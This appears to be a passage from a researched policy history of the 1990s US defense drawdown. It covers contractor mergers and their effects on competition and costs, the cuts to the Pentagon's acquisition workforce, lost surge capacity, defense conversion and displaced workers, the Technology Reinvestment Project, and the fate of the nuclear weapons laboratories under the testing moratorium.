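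$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$$

The same merger can therefore have different effects in different markets. In the market for weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had 20.68 percent of contract dollars and Lockheed had only 0.02 percent, so the predicted increase from their merger was 0.0001. In guided missiles, where Lockheed had 21.62 percent and Martin Marietta had 4.86 percent, the predicted increase was about 0.02. Carril and Duggan then checked whether contracting changed more in the markets where the mergers were predicted to have the largest effects. Their method accounted for permanent differences between markets and for changes that affected all markets in the same year.

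In the paper's example, two companies with 10 percent of a market each merge, which raises the index by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02. The paper estimates that the share of dollars awarded without competition or after a single bid rises by 3.41 times the change in the index. That is an increase of about 7 percentage points, compared with an average share of 42 percent. For the share of dollars awarded through cost-plus contracts, the multiplier is 2.56, which gives an increase of about 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 15 percent.

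These results could be misleading if companies chose to merge in markets where competition was already about to decline. Carril and Duggan tested for this with the failed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. If merger plans merely followed such a trend, competition should also have declined in the markets that this merger would have affected most, but it did not. The government may have opposed that merger because it was unusual, so Carril and Duggan also generated many imaginary mergers at random. Only about 4 percent of these produced a statistical result for competition as strong as the real mergers did. The figure was 7.6 percent for cost-plus contracts, so that finding is somewhat less secure.

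### Did weapons cost more?

Carril and Duggan found no clear increase in costs. Spending in the markets that the mergers had concentrated most fell relative to spending in other markets. This is weak evidence about prices, because the records do not show how many items the Pentagon bought. The Pentagon also changed contracts in the same markets less often after awarding them, which suggests fewer costly renegotiations.

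For a more direct test, Carril and Duggan compared 118 major weapons programs run by companies involved in the mergers with 76 run by other companies. After a merger, a program's estimated total cost was 1 to 2 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. However, their published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 13 percent, which could mean more than $1 billion in extra cost on a $10 billion program. The mergers might also have let the other companies raise their prices, which would hide an increase in this comparison, although Carril and Duggan saw no large rise in either group.

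Their preferred explanation is buyer power. The Pentagon is the main customer for many of these products, and sometimes the only one, so a contractor that overcharges on one program risks losing the next. Lockheed Martin, for example, gets about 70 percent of its revenue from the US government. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Mergers may also have cut the companies' costs enough to offset any higher profit margins. Augustine said in 1996 that the creation of Lockheed Martin had eliminated 14 million square feet of factory space and saved $1.8 billion a year. Or companies may have lowered quality instead of raising prices, for example by doing less field testing, which would not show up in contract records.

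### Fewer people to manage the contracts

Buyer power also depends on having skilled people to negotiate and supervise contracts. According to Mullins, the Pentagon's acquisition workforce shrank by 50 percent between 1989 and 1999. Representative Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House subcommittee on procurement, complained in 1995 that the Pentagon was full of "shoppers and buyers". The House voted to cut 30,000 of these jobs within a year, and the final law cut 15,000.

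The workload shrank much less than the number of buyers. Carril and Duggan's tables show that contract dollars fell by only 12 percent after inflation between fiscal 1990 and 2000, while the number of awards and contract changes rose by about a third. If buyer power kept prices down in the 1990s, it did so even though the government had far fewer people doing the buying. The damage from losing them may have appeared only after 2001, when the data end.

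The Pentagon began rebuilding this workforce in the 2010s, but staffing grew by only 21 percent between 2001 and 2015, while contract spending grew by 43 percent. In May 2024 the Army's head of acquisition, Doug Bush, told Congress that the contracting staff's workload had roughly doubled during the pandemic and that they had then moved directly to supplying Ukraine. The procurement increase requested for fiscal 2027 would add to their workload.

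### The lost capacity to expand production

Critics of the dinner today most often complain that it deprived the country of surge capacity, the ability to increase weapons production quickly in a war. The mergers were indeed meant to close underused factories, and the Pentagon helped pay for the closures. Augustine still defends Perry's choice, because the budget could not keep all the companies healthy, but he acknowledges that it left a smaller industry for a future war.

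Some of the loss of production capacity was deliberate. Gansler said in 1998 that the Pentagon no longer needed spare capacity for aircraft, ships and tanks, because these weapons would take longer to build than a war was likely to last. He still wanted standby capacity for ammunition and spare parts. He hoped to get it from factories that made both civilian and military goods and could switch between them, so that the Pentagon would not have to pay for idle plants.

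Mullins replies that decades of decisions to save money eliminated surge capacity. From the late 1970s, American manufacturers adopted just-in-time production, in which parts arrive only when a factory needs them. This saves on storage but leaves little in reserve. The Pentagon's contracts did not pay companies to keep spare capacity, so companies got rid of it.

The government had also repeatedly neglected or closed its own ammunition plants after earlier wars. By 1965 the Army had kept only 26 of 40 plants and was operating eight of them, and it ran short of ammunition in Vietnam, as it had in Korea. After the Cold War it closed plants again. Between 1990 and 2001, government ammunition facilities fell from 28 to 13, and those run by contractors fell from 163 to 69.

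The ammunition market best supports Mullins's argument. The government blocked a major ammunition merger in 1992, and this was one of only two markets in which GAO found no change in the number of prime contractors between 1990 and 1998. More than half of the ammunition facilities still closed, so preventing mergers would not have been enough to keep them open.

The argument fits missiles less well, because the number of contractors collapsed, and by 2022 three sources supplied 90 percent of American missiles. Mullins also separates the dinner too sharply from the pursuit of efficiency. Perry recommended mergers mainly to stop paying for half-empty factories, so the dinner was part of the policy that Mullins blames.

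Higgs's ratchet did not hold for the ability to rebuild. Officials meant to keep the capacity to make more ammunition, but they lost much of it because nobody paid to maintain it.

Mullins proposes writing spare capacity into contracts and rebuilding government production of ammunition and ships, which would mean paying for some idle plants in peacetime. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on restoring shipbuilding, and members of both parties introduced a bill to help American shipyards.

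## Moving defense workers and technology into civilian work

As defense plants closed, officials promoted "conversion". The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, defined the term in *Defense Conversion* (1993) as finding productive civilian uses for the people and resources that had gone to defense.

Defense conversion meant finding civilian uses for workers, factories and technology, and each posed a different problem. Laid-off machinists can move or retrain, and they do well if another employer will pay for their skills. A missile factory can't move, so its owner has to find a civilian product that will earn enough to cover the plant's costs. A new technology may take years to develop, so someone has to finance it before there are any customers.

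Mullins notes that conversion was easier after the Second World War because companies went back to making what they had made before the war. Many defense plants in 1990 had never made anything for civilians.

### Where the jobs disappeared

Private-sector jobs that depended on defense fell from 3.5 million in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996, according to *A Just Transition?* (Powers and Markusen 1999), a study for the Economic Policy Institute. Manufacturing lost about 920,000 of these jobs, nearly 5 percent of all American manufacturing jobs in 1987. The Pentagon also cut its own civilian staff by 104,000 between 1987 and 1992. *Reemploying Defense Workers* (Thomas, Glass and Smith 1993), written for the Congressional Budget Office, reported that the Pentagon planned to cut about 150,000 more by 1998.

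Powers and Markusen's figure of 1.4 million is a net fall in the number of jobs, though they write as if that many people had been laid off. Some workers retired or went straight to other jobs.

Los Angeles was hit hardest, losing 127,000 aerospace jobs, or 45 percent of its total, between 1988 and 1994. Long Island lost 20,000 defense jobs and St. Louis 15,000 between 1988 and 1993. Kodrzycki, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, estimated in *The Costs of Defense-Related Layoffs in New England* (1995) that the region lost about 114,000 defense jobs between 1989 and 1994, including jobs on military bases. These made up 31 percent of the region's net job losses in those years, which included its worst recession since the 1930s.

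Powers and Markusen argue that contractors cut more jobs than the fall in spending required. They blame the Pentagon for encouraging mergers, leaner production and export deals that moved work abroad. They cite nine large contractors whose combined sales fell by 5.7 percent between 1989 and 1997 while their workforce fell by just over 11 percent. But this means sales per worker rose by only 6 or 7 percent in eight years, which ordinary productivity growth could explain.

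### What happened to laid-off workers

Kodrzycki followed 5,001 laid-off defense workers who had registered at government assistance centers in Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont. Of those who lost their jobs in 1991 or earlier, 48 percent had found work through a center two years later. The figure was 63 percent for people laid off in 1992, when employment in the region began to recover. Those who found work had been jobless for a median of 11 months.

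The median new job paid 82 percent of the old hourly wage, and more than a fifth of those who found work took a pay cut of at least 40 percent. The results depended heavily on age and education.

| Group | Found work within 18 months (%) | Median new wage as % of old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 35 | 56 | 89 |
| 35 to 44 | 52 | 83 |
| 45 to 54 | 48 | 75 |
| 55 and over | 31 | 69 |
| High school diploma only | 52 | 77 |
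| College degree | 44 | 93 |

Some people who stopped visiting the centers may have found jobs on their own, so the true employment rates may be higher. People rehired by their old employer kept about 21 percentage points more of their former wage than similar people who went to a new employer. Part of workers' old pay evidently reflected experience or seniority that other companies would not pay for.

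Aerospace engineers laid off in California also struggled to find work. The Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness* reported on a study of unemployment insurance records, which found that 41 percent of these engineers, and 42 percent of workers over 55, were jobless for at least 27 weeks. *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers* (Thomas and Ong, 2002) likewise found that the state's displaced aerospace engineers spent long periods unemployed and earned less afterward.

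It is less clear whether defense workers fared worse than other people who lost factory jobs. In Kodrzycki's sample, 48 percent of those who found work took a pay cut of more than 20 percent, compared with 32 percent in national surveys of displaced workers. But those surveys covered the 1980s and the whole country, while the workers in Kodrzycki's sample were looking for jobs in a depressed region.

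Closer comparisons suggest that laid-off defense workers fared much like other laid-off workers. *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* compared California's aerospace workers with workers from the state's other durable-goods industries and found little difference in their experiences. Thomas and colleagues found that laid-off defense workers used up their unemployment benefits at about the same rate as other victims of mass layoffs. Large losses are also common outside defense. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms lost an average of 25 percent of their yearly earnings over the long term. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from losing a long-held industrial job, often in a weak economy, rather than from having worked in defense.

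The government spent little on retraining defense workers displaced from private companies. In 1993 the Clinton administration expected to spend $1.5 billion on retraining them between fiscal 1994 and 1997, but it spent only about $84 million, according to Powers and Markusen's figures. Including fiscal 1993, the total was $159 million, or about $114 for each of the 1.4 million jobs lost, though workers could also use general programs for the unemployed. Service members and the Pentagon's own civilian employees received $3.4 billion in transition aid.

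Training courses typically lasted nine to twelve weeks, which was too short to prepare a welder for a new profession. Officials at the New England centers also asked "retraining for what?", because manufacturing was shrinking and no other well-paying industry was clearly about to expand.

Some local projects took a better approach. The submarine builder Electric Boat, in Groton, Connecticut, laid off more than 6,000 people after 1989. Its unions helped run a program that looked for local employers who needed shipyard skills. The program helped some workers get certified in the construction trades and sent others to short courses in computer-controlled machining or fiber-optic installation. But overall, defense workers in the main federal program for displaced workers found jobs at about the same rate as other participants.

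### Why most contractors stayed in defense

The Defense Conversion Commission began work in April 1992 to assess the consequences of the drawdown. In its report, *Adjusting to the Drawdown* (1992), the commission urged the Pentagon to identify the research and development skills it needed to keep. Platt's staff paper for the commission, *Defense Drawdown* (1993), examined the 25 largest contractors. The companies regarded the fall in spending as permanent, but their financial survival was not in danger. Platt expected them to try only modest commercial ventures, close to what they already did well.

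Platt's account of the defense market helps explain their caution. Contractors had expensive overhead, specialized staff and equipment with few civilian uses, and the government owned much of their research. They were also used to the Pentagon financing their work. It reimbursed large companies for 85 percent of their costs as they went along, whereas a company developing a civilian product usually has to risk its own money.

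Merging with another company or selling a defense division to a competitor was simpler than moving into civilian work, and it paid well. Most companies involved in such deals outperformed the stock market in the first seven years of the 1990s, according to Powers and Markusen. They also report that companies that found civilian customers generally kept their sales steady and avoided layoffs. The others may not have been able to do the same, since the companies with the most adaptable products had the best reasons to try.

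Small suppliers faced similar limits. *California's Shrinking Defense Contractors* (Vernez, Dardia and colleagues, 1996) studied 25 in southern California. Electronics and materials firms were generally better at replacing lost revenue than machine shops and makers of aircraft parts. Few of the suppliers had used federal conversion programs, though quite a few had received state money to retrain workers. Most had shrunk, but their managers thought they could return to peak production within a few months.

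The Department of Labor tried to prevent layoffs by helping companies plan for new markets and train their existing staff. In South Bend, Indiana, AM General worked with its union to improve production of the Humvee, a military vehicle, and sell it to civilians. This averted 400 planned layoffs. But in Massachusetts, at least, the program chose companies that already had a plan to diversify, so its successes are weak evidence of what such help could do for an ordinary defense plant.

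### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The Clinton administration's best-known conversion program was the Technology Reinvestment Project, which supported dual-use technology (technology with both military and civilian uses). Congress created it in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1993. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, led the project. The Department of Energy, NASA and other civilian agencies took part, according to the American Institute of Physics.

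Companies and their partners competed for awards and had to pay at least half the cost of their projects. In the first competition, applicants also had to show that within five years their technology could survive commercially without more federal money. Developing new technologies received the most attention, but the program also helped small manufacturers adopt existing ones and paid for engineering education.

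Hi-Shear, a California company that made explosive cartridges for aircraft ejector seats, won an $800,000 contract in October 1993. It used the same kind of cartridge to power a rescue tool for cutting people out of wrecked cars. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the tool was 70 percent lighter than competing hydraulic equipment. By March 1995 Hi-Shear had spent $530,000 of public money and $1.2 million of its own, shipped 100 cutters and added ten employees. The cartridges were not powerful enough for a second tool, for forcing wreckage apart.

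Supporters of conversion had hoped for products like the cutter, but products that created ten jobs each could not offset the cuts. Thomas and colleagues compared the $881 million that Congress had provided for dual-use programs in 1993 with the similar budget of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos directly employed 7,820 people and might have supported 16,000 jobs in all, while the defense industry was expected to lose about 250,000 jobs that year.

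Many ARPA officials did not see creating jobs as their task. One union leader recalled the message as "this isn't about jobs". Labor unions won the right to apply for funding but failed to make saving jobs a criterion for awards.

Issues in Science and Technology's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* says that supporters of the Technology Reinvestment Project had promised more innovation, stronger American companies and easier conversion. These promises helped the program through Congress but left it open to attack from several sides. Critics such as Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican who became chairman of the Appropriations Committee, thought it wasted defense money on civilian projects. By 1995 ARPA was giving military needs more weight, according to GAO's *Technology Reinvestment Project* (1995). The program still ended, even though a 1996 analysis that Powers and Markusen cite found that more than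 80 percent of its projects already had a strong defense focus.

Funding fell from $472 million in fiscal 1993 to $85 million in fiscal 1997 and totaled about $1.4 billion. Laser Focus World's *Dual-use technology is still big business* (1997) reports that the Pentagon announced two smaller replacements in January 1997. Congress ended the program within about four years, although Thomas and colleagues had warned that programs are easier to create than to end.

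The Pentagon later released a study of 112 of the program's 133 development projects, which found benefits at several levels, according to SSTI, a group that follows technology policy. The Potomac Institute, a research organization that wrote a history of the program, cautioned that its own statistics showed the program's scale but not whether it had succeeded.

### Buying from commercial companies

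The government could also change how it bought things, so that commercial companies would sell to the military without becoming defense contractors. Many avoided military work because the Pentagon demanded special accounting and detailed records of their costs. This was a serious problem by the 1990s because commercial companies were advancing rapidly in fields such as electronics.

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which Clinton signed in October 1994, directed agencies to prefer commercial products that met their needs. It widened the definition of a commercial product to include goods with minor modifications for government use and new versions not yet on sale. It also exempted sales of these products from many rules for government contractors and made it easier for sellers to avoid disclosing their costs. The act raised the limit on purchases made under simplified procedures from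 $25,000 to as much as $100,000.

The administration's dual-use strategy, published by the Office of Science and Technology Policy (1995), was founded on purchasing reform and called for dual-use research, factories that made both civilian and military goods, and commercial parts in weapons. The last two were harder to achieve than the first. According to Platt, commercial goods and services already made up 30 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending in fiscal 1983, but these included items such as food, clothing and office supplies. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the savings from using commercial industry might be smaller and take longer to arrive than some advocates had claimed.

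Mullins reports that thirty years later, leaders in government and business agree that the gap between the military's technology and the private sector's is wider than ever. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered another reform of how the Pentagon buys software. Easier purchasing rules were clearly not enough to close the gap, though this does not prove that the 1994 act failed, because commercial technology has advanced very quickly.

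### Markets or planning?

Thomas and colleagues argued for relying on the market. They calculated that a full economic recovery would create 9 million jobs between 1993 and 1997, more than seven times the expected defense job losses. Clinton's conversion plan would cost $19.3 billion over the same five years, too little to replace the demand lost as defense spending fell a total of $128 billion below its 1993 level.

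Powers and Markusen answered that the defense industry had never been an ordinary market, because the Pentagon was its main customer and had encouraged workers and companies to specialize. They argued that the government therefore had a special duty to help them adapt. They wanted longer retraining, support for companies that kept their workers, and government purchases of new civilian products.

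The evidence suggests that economic growth helped displaced defense workers find jobs but did not restore their pay. Kodrzycki estimated that each additional percentage point of local unemployment reduced a worker's chance of finding a job by about 20 percent. Many who found work still took large pay cuts, especially older people. These losses are a good argument for public help, though the California comparison suggests offering it to all displaced workers. It is unknown whether long retraining would have restored defense workers' wages, because the government never paid for it on a large scale.

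The market argument is stronger for companies. Large contractors prospered without converting, and the small suppliers in California adapted largely without federal conversion programs. The disadvantage was political, because companies that stayed in defense still depended on military spending. Powers and Markusen describe how contractors, Pentagon officials, members of Congress and some unions lobbied against deeper cuts, as Higgs would have expected.

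The case for planning is strongest in technology, but only where the government is also willing to buy the results. The Pentagon had created early markets for computer chips and communications satellites by buying them as well as paying for research. The Technology Reinvestment Project paid for research but guaranteed no buyers. Powers and Markusen wanted the government to buy products such as solar panels and alternative-fuel vehicles, but the government used most of the defense savings to reduce the deficit.

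## The nuclear weapons laboratories

Three government laboratories had developed every American nuclear weapon. By 1993 they had no new warheads to design and could no longer conduct nuclear test explosions. Some members of Congress proposed converting one of them to civilian work, but all three kept their weapons work, and within a few years the nuclear weapons budget was rising again.

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, opened in 1943 to build the first atomic bombs. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos. Both design the nuclear explosive inside a weapon. Sandia, founded in 1949 and based in New Mexico, engineers nearly all of the weapon's other parts, such as the electronics that arm and detonate it.

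### What shrank and what stayed

Victor Reis ran the Energy Department's weapons programs from 1993 to 1999. Robert Civiak examined the programs' budget at the White House until 1999 and then wrote a critical study for Tri-Valley CAREs, an antinuclear group in Livermore. The table draws on *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016), *Managing the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Civiak, 2000) and *The Stockpile Stewardship and Management Program* (Department of Energy, 1995).

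| | Cold War | After the drawdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warheads | more than 30,000 at the peak | about 11,000 in 1993 |
| Test explosions | about one a week at the peak | none after 1992 |
| Production plants | 7 | 4 in 1995 |
| Workers at laboratories and plants | more than 100,000 | more than 25,000 in 2000 |
| Yearly spending on weapons work, in 2000 dollars | $3.8 billion on average | nearly $5 billion in 2000 |
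| Weapons laboratories | 3 | 3 |

The number of warheads had begun to fall before 1985. Between 1988 and 1994, the United States cut its long-range warheads by 59 percent and its shorter-range nuclear weapons by 90 percent. Spending on the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry long-range warheads fell from $47.8 billion in 1984 to $13.5 billion in 1994, in 1994 dollars, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (1995).

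The drawdown affected the weapons factories most. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, and shipped its last one for a new weapon in 1989. President George H. W. Bush later announced that the plant would not reopen. That ended production of the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles, with only about a third of the planned number built (Scheber, 2025).

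The laboratories had a much milder decline. A science adviser at Los Alamos told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that research budgets were falling "noticeably and painfully", but weapons spending stopped falling the next year. In 1996 Livermore still had about 7,200 full-time employees and $900 million a year in funding, and the three laboratories together received about $3.5 billion. In 1999 Los Alamos employed 7,000 people and Sandia 7,500, according to Government Executive's *The Weapons Laboratories* (1999). About a third of Livermore's resources went to research other than weapons work.

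### The testing moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration did not follow, and he later resumed them under pressure from the Soviet military. In October 1991 he announced a one-year pause. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed it and asked the United States to join.

Congress responded in 1992 with an amendment by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell. It suspended American tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 tests to fix specific safety and reliability problems. It required all testing to end by September 30, 1996, if other countries had stopped. Bush signed it reluctantly.

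The physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in these events, writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that in the spring of 1993 officials asked Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests. Livermore and Los Alamos wanted six each, and the other three were for Britain, which had no test site of its own. O'Leary astonished her staff by asking to hear the arguments first.

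Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, told O'Leary that they doubted the technical case for the tests. The laboratories did not appear to have specific concerns about any warhead's reliability. The only new safety feature they proposed was a less sensitive explosive for the warheads on submarine missiles, and the Navy had already rejected it. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, favored the tests for a political reason. He thought that the Senate would ratify a test ban treaty only if the laboratory directors supported it, and that allowing the tests would persuade them to do so.

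O'Leary decided that the tests were unnecessary. Von Hippel heard that the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all disagreed with her, but President Clinton took her side. On July 3, 1993, he extended the moratorium.

### Funding in return for a test ban

The laboratories had traditionally opposed a test ban, as Reis recalls in an account for Los Alamos National Laboratory. Von Hippel remembers that this changed when O'Leary was clearly unconvinced and Al Narath, the director of Sandia, told her in effect that the laboratories could accept her view if they got "as much funding for not testing" as they had received for testing.

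This is von Hippel's memory of a conversation 26 years earlier, and he had opposed the tests. But Reis, who worked with the laboratories to design the new program, gives a similar account of the money. He and his coauthors write that "there would be no so-called peace dividend." His team estimated that the program would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as the testing program.

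When von Hippel joined the White House staff in September 1993, he found that a National Security Council official was requiring the budget office to allot at least $3.6 billion a year to the weapons program and to give the laboratories great freedom in spending it. A law passed that year also directed the Energy Department to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons.

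The laboratories were still needed to look after the country's thousands of warheads. But the White House was protecting their total funding while they were still choosing their projects, which supports Higgs's view that organizations outlast the emergencies that created them.

On August 11, 1995, Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. He made American participation conditional on a strong research program, modern laboratories and the ability to resume testing. He also asked Congress for bipartisan support "over the next decade and beyond", according to the White House (1995).

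Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Three former senior officials, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, told senators that nobody had yet shown the country could maintain its weapons indefinitely without tests. Opponents also doubted that inspectors could detect cheating. The United States never ratified the treaty, but it kept the moratorium and the program meant to make the treaty acceptable.

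### How stockpile stewardship works

During the Cold War the United States usually replaced its warheads before they grew old. In 1995 their average age was 12 to 13 years, about as high as it had ever been. The Energy Department expected that by 2010 nearly all the warhead types it was keeping would reach or pass their design lives of 20 to 25 years.

Stockpile stewardship is the program for keeping these weapons safe and reliable without exploding any. It starts with annual inspections, in which technicians withdraw eleven warheads of each type, take them apart, test the components and reassemble most of the warheads. They can test nearly everything except the nuclear explosive itself. Each year they dismantle an average of one nuclear explosive per warhead type and examine its parts.

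Experiments show how weapon materials behave. At Los Alamos, scientists use powerful X-rays to photograph mock pits, made of metals other than plutonium, as explosives crush them. In Nevada, they use real plutonium, but too little to start a nuclear explosion. Livermore's National Ignition Facility fires 192 lasers at a tiny fuel capsule to create some of the conditions inside an exploding weapon.

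Computer simulations connect these results to the performance of a whole weapon. Suppose inspectors find a part that has shrunk with age. Scientists first check that their model reproduces measurements from past explosive tests of the same design, then run it with the shrunken part. The weapon can stay in service if the predicted loss of power is small, but engineers replace the part if the loss is large or very uncertain.

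In 1993 planners thought they had ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the best then available, because the scientists with nuclear testing experience would soon retire. The laboratories met that goal by buying machines with many processors working at once.

No experiment reproduces a complete nuclear explosion, so the program also relies on expert judgment. Each year the secretaries of defense and energy, advised by the laboratory directors, report on whether the stockpile is still safe and reliable. Reis and colleagues note that they had certified it every year up to 2016. That record is reassuring, but outsiders can't easily check it because the laboratories both supply the evidence and receive much of the funding.

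Many experts had feared that helium from radioactive decay would make old plutonium pits swell and weaken. The program's scientists tested both pits from the stockpile and artificially aged plutonium, and found no such swelling. In 2006 they estimated that most types of pit would last at least 85 years, although they lacked complete data on how old plutonium behaves when explosives compress it. The finding made replacing Rocky Flats much less urgent.

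### Why Livermore kept its weapons work

The new program did not obviously need two laboratories that designed nuclear explosives. In 1992 George Brown, chairman of the House science committee, proposed turning Livermore into a civilian laboratory and moving its weapons work to Los Alamos. According to Mello's *Livermore National Laboratory* (1996), a House Republican later introduced a bill for a laboratory closure commission modeled on the one for military bases.

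In 1994, the Congressional Budget Office studied a broader option that would have put all design work in one laboratory, ended testing in Nevada and canceled the National Ignition Facility. *CBO Paper Looks at DOE's Nuclear Weapons Labs* (1994), a news report from the American Institute of Physics, put the estimated savings at $365 million a year from 1999.

In February 1995, a task force led by Robert Galvin of the electronics company Motorola published its own plan in the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories*. The task force did not recommend closing Livermore, but proposed that it transfer its nuclear materials work to Los Alamos over five years, as far as this was cost-efficient. Livermore would also transfer its support for existing warheads to the other laboratories as security needs allowed.

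Livermore would keep its nonproliferation work. It would also keep enough design expertise to check Los Alamos's work for several years, while officials developed another source of independent review. The task force did not think the need for such reviews justified two design laboratories.

In May 1995 the Energy Department said it was still reviewing the proposal. Clinton settled the matter on September 25 by declaring in his *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories* (1995) that "the continued vitality of all three" weapons laboratories was essential.

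O'Leary said the Pentagon was not comfortable without an independent reviewer outside Los Alamos, according to AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995). A University of California panel had also advised keeping all three laboratories for about ten years, because the science needed to replace testing was still immature. The panel's technical argument was reasonable, but the university managed both Livermore and Los Alamos, so it had an interest in the outcome.

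The test ban also made it harder to cut Livermore. Clinton said he could seek the treaty because the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the weapons without tests. He declared all three laboratories essential six weeks after announcing his decision to seek it. Taking away Livermore's weapons work could have lost him the support of one of the directors he was relying on.

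Galvin's task force had also weakened its own proposal by supporting the National Ignition Facility. It recognized that building the facility's lasers at Livermore would strengthen weapons design there. Von Hippel calls the $3.5 billion project a "lifeline" for a laboratory that some in the administration considered redundant.

Nothing changed in those ten years. In 2005 another task force raised the possibility of closing one of the two design laboratories, but both are still open. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* reported warnings that proposals to close sites could meet "fatal political opposition".

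### Reducing while keeping the ability to rebuild

While Galvin's task force was at work, the Pentagon was completing the first Nuclear Posture Review, the nuclear counterpart of the Bottom-Up Review. Clinton approved its recommendations in September 1994. The Pentagon described the policy as "lead but hedge". The United States would lead by cutting its weapons, in the hope that other countries would follow, and hedge by keeping the means to reverse the cuts.

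The review planned for 3,000 to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads, the limit in a treaty with Russia that neither country had yet ratified. The warheads would sit on 14 submarines, about 500 land-based missiles and 86 bombers. The main danger was that hard-liners would take power in Moscow. Defense Secretary William Perry told reporters he wanted to "hedge against a reversal of reform in Russia", according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), which found the review disappointing.

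Much of the hedge consisted of unused capacity on missiles. Submarine missiles would carry fewer warheads than they could hold, so the Navy could add more without building new missiles, as long as spare warheads were available. About six years later, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Plan to Renovate Aging Warheads Stirs Opposition* reported that the Energy Department planned to refurbish more than 6,000 warheads, including an "inactive reserve" of 2,500 to 3,000.

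The laboratories were another part of the hedge. In its 1995 plan, the Energy Department promised to preserve the ability to resume testing and production, and the option of developing new weapons. To maintain testing skills, the laboratories would continue related experiments and record the experience of people who had run tests.

Military resistance may explain why the review did not go further. Nukestrat's *Nuclear Forces; Post 1994* reports that the review's working groups collapsed halfway through after an apparent revolt inside the Pentagon. Advisers to the commander of American nuclear forces then supplied what amounted to the review's blueprint.

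The hedge protected the government's ability to design weapons much better than its ability to build them. With Rocky Flats closed, the country had no plant that could make pits in quantity, and Galvin's task force saw no need for more investment in production.

### Would copying old designs have been cheaper?

Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, thought the government was paying for far more science than it needed. He proposed keeping small teams of experts and having the factories replace worn-out parts of proven weapons with copies. He estimated that this and other cuts to the weapons complex would save about $2 billion a year.

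Jonathan Katz, a physicist at Washington University, had made a related argument in 1994 in *The Case Against Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship*. Civiak credits him with the name "curatorship" for treating warheads like museum pieces and repairing them only when they show damage. Kidder and Richard Garwin, another former weapons designer, proposed a more active plan called "remanufacturing," in which factories would replace the nuclear explosives with close copies every 25 to 30 years, before any problem appeared.

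Civiak estimated the yearly cost of each approach over the following five to ten years, in millions of dollars.

| | Stewardship | Remanufacturing | Curatorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | 2,150 | 1,275 | 700 |
| Inspection and testing of parts | 725 | 725 | 730 |
| Manufacturing | 1,725 | 1,675 | 1,050 |
| Other | 300 | 250 | 220 |
| Total | 4,900 | 3,925 | 2,700 |

Remanufacturing would have saved only about $1 billion a year, because its supporters still wanted a strong research program and the factories would have stayed busy. Curatorship would have saved more than twice as much, mostly by ending research. These estimates come from Civiak, who was a critic but had spent a decade examining this budget for the White House.

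The critics' best evidence came from the stockpile's history. Civiak found that inspections, not test explosions, had revealed the vast majority of defects. Most of these defects appeared in warheads less than four years old, and nearly all were in parts other than the nuclear explosive. The Energy Department countered that nearly half of the weapon types introduced since 1970 had needed explosive tests after development to check or fix problems. Civiak replied that most such tests had only confirmed what engineers already knew.

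Jeanloz (2000), in *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, took a position between the two. He considered explosive tests too few and too destructive to monitor aging weapons well, but argued that inspections should be combined with basic research into how the parts age. Curatorship would have cut that research heavily.

Defenders of the laboratories also doubted that factories could copy old weapons exactly. Linton Brooks, who headed the nuclear weapons agency in the early 2000s, warned that small changes would accumulate until nobody could be sure that a rebuilt warhead matched the one originally tested. Someone has to judge whether each change matters, and the Energy Department expected that skill to fade as experienced designers retired.

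Mello thought this showed that the program was "really more about maintaining scientists than it is about maintaining warheads". The Energy Department would have agreed in part, since it wrote in its plan that without tests, confidence in the weapons would depend on confidence in the people judging them.

The plutonium research supports the critics' belief that the weapons were aging slowly, but it took years of laboratory work to establish this. That is a good argument for research on aging materials, though not for every large project. The National Ignition Facility is harder to justify as maintenance. According to Mello, it would mainly study a part of the weapon that had hardly ever caused trouble. The facility did not achieve its main goal, a fusion reaction that released more energy than the lasers delivered, until December 2022.

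The argument for two design laboratories is that they can review each other's work independently, which is valuable when nobody can check a judgment by exploding a weapon. Mello replied that Livermore and Los Alamos mostly protected each other's funding, and that both had missed several serious design errors. A count of the mistakes each laboratory caught in the other's work would help test the argument, but many of the details are secret.

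### Testing and production in 2026

The laboratories have since grown well beyond their 1990s size. Congress gave the weapons program about $19 billion for fiscal 2024, well over twice the Cold War average after adjusting for inflation. Los Alamos had more than 15,000 employees by then. Von Hippel blames the rising cost on poor management in the agency that runs the program, as well as on stewardship.

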